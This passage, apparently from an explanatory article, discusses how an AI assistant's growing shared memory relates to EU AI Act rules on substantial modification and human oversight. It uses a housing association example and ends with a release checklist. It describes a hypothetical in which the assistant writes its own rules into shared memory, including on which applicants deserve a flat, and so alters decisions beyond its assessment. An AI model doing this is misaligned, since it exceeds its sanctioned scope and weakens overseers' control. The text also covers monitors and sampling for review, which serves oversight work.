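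Memory growth may become a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), however, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

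A provider could document that the memory will hold tenants' preferences and repair notes up to a certain size, and test it at that size. Growth within those limits would then probably not be a substantial modification. If the assistant began saving rules about which applicants deserve a flat, the provider's assessment might no longer cover what the system does. The counterargument that saving a note is ordinary use, not a change to the system, is more convincing for one preference than for a set of rules that alters housing decisions.

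It is also unclear who is responsible for the change. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If the association only switched memory on and the assistant wrote the rules, the association and the provider could each argue that the other made the change. Their contract should specify who approves shared memory and who retests the system.

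### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much. Oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

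Neither article mentions memory, but they are better read as requiring that overseers have access to the entries behind important answers and a way to freeze or reset them. An employee who cannot see the 24-hour note may take a broken promise for an isolated mistake, and stopping the assistant does not remove the note. An operator could still argue that it is enough for an employee to be able to reject an answer and stop the assistant. The duties in both articles would apply to the association only if its assistant were high-risk, and only from 2 December 2027 under the agreed postponement. The GDPR's accuracy rule already applies to entries about tenants.

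### Thousands of notes

The obvious objection is that nobody can read thousands of memories, and that tenants would not want an employee to try. Sampling reduces both problems. If a share p of the entries is faulty, a random sample of n entries contains at least one faulty entry with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of memory entries are faulty, a sample of 300 will include at least one faulty entry 95% of the time. But if only one of 10,000 entries is a harmful rule, a sample of that size has a 3% chance of including it. Sampling therefore suits ordinary facts, but a person should read every shared instruction. A housing association should have few shared instructions, and they rarely need to include personal details.

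Automated review can cover the rest. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the question and the retrieved memories before the model answers. It caught 97% of the violations caused by memory in the medical simulation and 98% in the registrar simulation. Its published scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false in the first and three fifths in the second. That share would probably be higher in everyday use, where fewer answers are risky.

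For that reason, when a warning appears, the software should first answer without memory or leave out the suspicious item, not send Mara's notes to an employee. Reviewers could see counts and redacted examples, and open a full entry only for a recorded reason. A model that reviews memories also processes personal data, so its logs need the same limits as the assistant's. Some private entries will get no human review, which is easier to accept if the assistant cannot use them to make important decisions.

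### A release check for shared memory

Suppose version 41 of the shared memory is in use and the assistant proposes the 24-hour note for version 42.

1. **Hold the note** in a queue that the assistant cannot read. Record its author, date and lineage.
2. **Classify it.** It tells the assistant what to do, so the repairs manager reads it in full and checks it against the contractors' actual waiting times.
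3. **Check its sources.** Remove personal details, and make sure that the note reveals nothing from one tenant's private memory to others.
4. **Build test copies** of versions 41 and 42 with invented tenants. Test each at its present size and at the size expected in six months.
5. **Ask the same 300 questions** with version 41, version 42 and memory off, in fresh sessions with memory writing disabled. Include urgent and minor repairs, requests the assistant should refuse, mistaken claims by tenants, and tasks that need memory.
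6. **Apply limits set beforehand.** Version 42 must do better than no memory on the tasks that need it, and cause no new serious failure. Even with no failures in 300 questions, the true rate on similar questions could be as high as 1.2%, so a person should also read every answer that got worse.
7. **Compare the change with the provider's documentation.** If the assistant is high-risk and the change falls outside the documented limits, ask the provider before release whether it needs a new assessment.
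8. **Approve, edit or reject the note.** Here the manager replaces it with "Give the date shown in the repairs calendar", and the association tests the new wording.
9. **Release it to a small share of conversations first,** with further changes to the shared memory frozen. Repeat the questions after a week. If the answers get worse, return to version 41 and reapply any deletions made since.
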